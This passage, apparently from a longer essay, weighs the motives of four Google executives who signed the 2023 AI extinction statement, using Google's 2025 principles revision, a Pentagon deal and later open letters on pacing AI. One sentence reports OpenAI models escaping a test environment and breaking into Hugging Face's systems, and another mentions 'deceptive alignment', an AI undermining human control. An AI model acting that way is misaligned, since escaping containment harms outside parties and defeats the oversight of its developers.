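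If the signatories had been quiet because speaking up was difficult, they would probably have talked more about extinction after signing. Manyika did, but only in 2026, when the heads of rival companies were also discussing the danger. Croak, Yagnik and Matias have made no known public remarks about the risk, and may not have wanted to do more than sign.

### Publicity, regulation and distraction

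Some newspaper commentators suspected that the executives signed for public relations. A company can gain when people believe its products are powerful enough to end the world, because that belief impresses customers and investors. Others suspected that the motive was regulatory capture, in which established companies help write rules that suit them and burden smaller competitors.

Timnit Gebru, who used to be on the Google team that Croak took over in 2021, objected to the emphasis on AI systems acting on their own, especially when it came from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies."

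A desire for publicity would explain some of the four executives' signatures better than others. It fits Manyika best, since part of his job is to explain Google to outsiders and he had already said he would welcome regulation. Croak's signature did little for Google's image, because CAIS's press release left out her employer. The first news reports did not mention Yagnik or Matias.

More than 100 AI professors also signed, and most had no AI company to promote. Their signatures show that people could worry about extinction from AI without a commercial motive, but they don't rule out such a motive among the executives.

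Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a different criticism, suggesting that the statement might come from what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of futurist philosophies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. This is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the statement was a publicity stunt, because people who sign out of ideology believe what they sign. The four executives' known public remarks do not tie them to these philosophies. Ray Kurzweil, who also signed from Google and has long predicted that humans will merge with AI, fits the description much better.

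Critics, some of them at Human Rights Watch, also saw the statement as a distraction and wanted scientists to focus on the known harms of AI instead of speculative future ones. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, replied, "Societies can manage multiple risks at once; it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'"

Croak is a good example for Hendrycks because she signed even though she ran a center that worked on bias and unreliable systems. But his reply shows only that a society can deal with both those problems and the risk of extinction. A company with limited money and patience might still neglect one of them, and the reply doesn't explain why anyone signed.

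### Agreement at a low price

The 2023 statement commits its signatories to nothing, and it attracted company leaders who had not supported the pause letter two months earlier. Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support that letter, according to the online guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* This suggests that executives will acknowledge a danger more readily than accept limits on their work.

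In May 2023, a senior Google employee who talked about human extinction ran a small risk of annoying colleagues and embarrassing the company. Manyika and Croak took that risk on the first day, although Demis Hassabis's signature gave them cover. If Yagnik and Matias signed later, they took a smaller risk, because they could already see that Google had not punished anyone for signing.

The executives could have signed sincerely even if signing required little of them. People sincerely agree with many things they would give up little for, so this explanation is compatible with CAIS's. The later actions of the executives and their company, when more was at stake, are better evidence of how much the concern mattered to them.

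### The 2025 revision of Google's AI Principles

In 2018 Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract for AI work, known as Project Maven, after resignations and a petition from thousands of employees. It then published a set of AI principles. As late as 30 January 2025, according to Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, these listed four "Applications we will not pursue":

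- weapons
- surveillance
- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- uses that contravene widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google removed the list on 4 February. Manyika and Hassabis wrote the announcement, as the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* reported.

They gave several reasons in Google's post *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that the G7 and other bodies had published common frameworks for developing it safely. They also described a "global competition" for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They therefore wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security."

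In place of the list, Google would assess whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh potential risks" and whether the customer needed custom development or only widely available technology. Manyika and Hassabis wrote in the post that Google's work would stay consistent with international law and human rights, but they did not mention weapons or surveillance.

The spread of AI is a fair reason to revise rules from 2018. A company that sells one general model to millions of customers cannot control every use the way it could control a few research projects. But Google could have acknowledged this and still promised not to build weapons. National security and competition are the only reasons in the post that explain why Google dropped that promise.

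Human rights groups objected at once. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argued that the new principles promised to "align with" human rights without explaining how. The organization wasn't sure how closely Google had followed the old principles, but noted that employees could at least cite them when opposing a project. It concluded that voluntary guidelines cannot replace law.

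The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new wording on human rights "almost meaningless". In Amnesty International's press release *Global* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi warned that Google could now sell technology for mass surveillance and for software that speeds up decisions to kill. He urged the company to reverse the change.

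The same post announced that Google had updated its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for testing its most powerful models and limiting their dangers, with stricter precautions against some extreme risks. The new version covered "deceptive alignment", which the post described as the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control. Manyika had therefore put his name to a warning about loss of control 19 months before his essay for the DeepMind Institute.

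In this post, Google dropped promises about present harms and took on more work against future ones. Critics who complained in 2023 that talk of extinction distracted from present harms could cite it, but nothing in the post suggests that one change caused the other. The reasons Manyika and Hassabis gave for dropping the promises had nothing to do with extinction.

The revision also does not show that Manyika had stopped worrying about extinction. Someone can fear an uncontrollable AI and also want democracies to have the best military technology, perhaps because he expects other governments to be less careful. These positions conflict somewhat, since a race between countries leaves less time for safety work, and Human Rights Watch predicted a "race to the bottom". Manyika was clearly willing to defend the change publicly under his own name, but how much say he had in the decision is unknown.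 Croak, Yagnik and Matias did not write the announcement, so in their case the revision is evidence only of company policy.

Google went further in April 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. Google confirmed the deal one day after more than 580 employees urged Sundar Pichai to refuse such an arrangement. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) adds that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this", according to Fortune (2026).

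Google had not accepted every kind of military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The withdrawal fits the 2025 post's distinction between custom projects and general technology, but The Next Web doubted that the distinction means much on classified networks. None of the four executives is known to have had a role in either decision, so neither is evidence of what they believe.

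### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

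A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Even so, the statement didn't call for a slowdown yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one.

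The frontier lab employees' open letter was deliberately mild. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praised its drafters for leaving out the full scale of the existential threat, because this let people sign without accepting a particular view of it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, called the text "softpedaling" for much the same reason. The letter's request was more specific than anything in the 2023 statement, but an executive worried about AI could have signed it fairly comfortably.

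None of the four is among the named signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from that day posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The list has 1,134 signatories, 191 of whom work at Google. Rif A. Saurous, a Google research director when he signed the 2023 statement, is listed as a principal research scientist. Seniority did not prevent people from signing, since Anca Dragan, Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, both did.

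The copy of 28 July names 867 signatories. The other 267, including dozens from Google, are anonymous, so one of the four could be among them. The four may also have signed after that date, as other well-known people did. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324 on 2 August, 190 more than in the copy. He mentions Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs his own company and is missing from the copy.

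Even a confirmed absence would be weak evidence of what they believe. Hassabis is also missing from the 28 July copy. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported his plan for a body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Sam Altman is missing too, although Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

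An executive could have many reasons not to sign. He might prefer another plan, or worry that readers would take his signature as his company's position. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, but Mowshowitz records no endorsement from Google. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is another possible reason. A signatory at Google DeepMind mentioned it as an obstacle to coordination. Some executives may not have been asked, or may have been too busy.

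A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why signing is much stronger evidence than not signing. Suppose 10% of executives who take extreme AI risk seriously would sign a statement about it, and 1% of other executives would. An observer who starts out 50% confident that an executive takes the risk seriously should become about 91% confident if the executive signs, but should fall only to about 48% if the executive doesn't. On these numbers, the four signatures of 2023 should change the observer's view far more than four missing names in 2026.

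The absences are still consistent with the explanation that the executives signed the 2023 statement because it asked little of them. Swante Scholz, a Google software engineer, signed with the comment "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. None of the four executives is known to have publicly made a comparable criticism of Google. Manyika's view that capabilities should not advance faster than the ability to manage risks would support the request in Pacing the Frontier, but he has not publicly applied it to his own company's pace.

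### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

Two other statements, both from autumn 2025, asked for more. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during a session of the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree on international limits that AI must not cross. None of the four executives is among the initial signatories on its *Individual Signatories* page, but they could be among the many people who signed later.

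More than 20 employees of Google and Google DeepMind were initial signatories, including Saurous again and Turner, the critic of the Pentagon deal. Most are researchers and engineers, and none has an executive title. Jimena Sofía Viveros Alvarez, a former member of the UN advisory body that Manyika co-chaired, also signed. Manyika therefore knew at least one supporter of the idea, but there is no record of whether anyone invited him to join.

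The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists dozens of supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Wozniak, but no current Google executive. The Future of Life Institute has counted 134,015 signatures, so the four executives could have signed without appearing on that list.

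It would be surprising if the executives had signed a call to ban superintelligence. Google DeepMind is trying to build AI that matches the human brain, and many researchers expect such systems to lead to superintelligence. An executive who signed would be asking governments to stop his own employer, and would probably have to explain why he still worked there. Someone can take extinction risk seriously and still oppose a ban, perhaps because he expects safety research to keep up or doubts that other countries would comply. A missing signature here is therefore even weaker evidence about what an executive believes than a signature missing from Pacing the Frontier.
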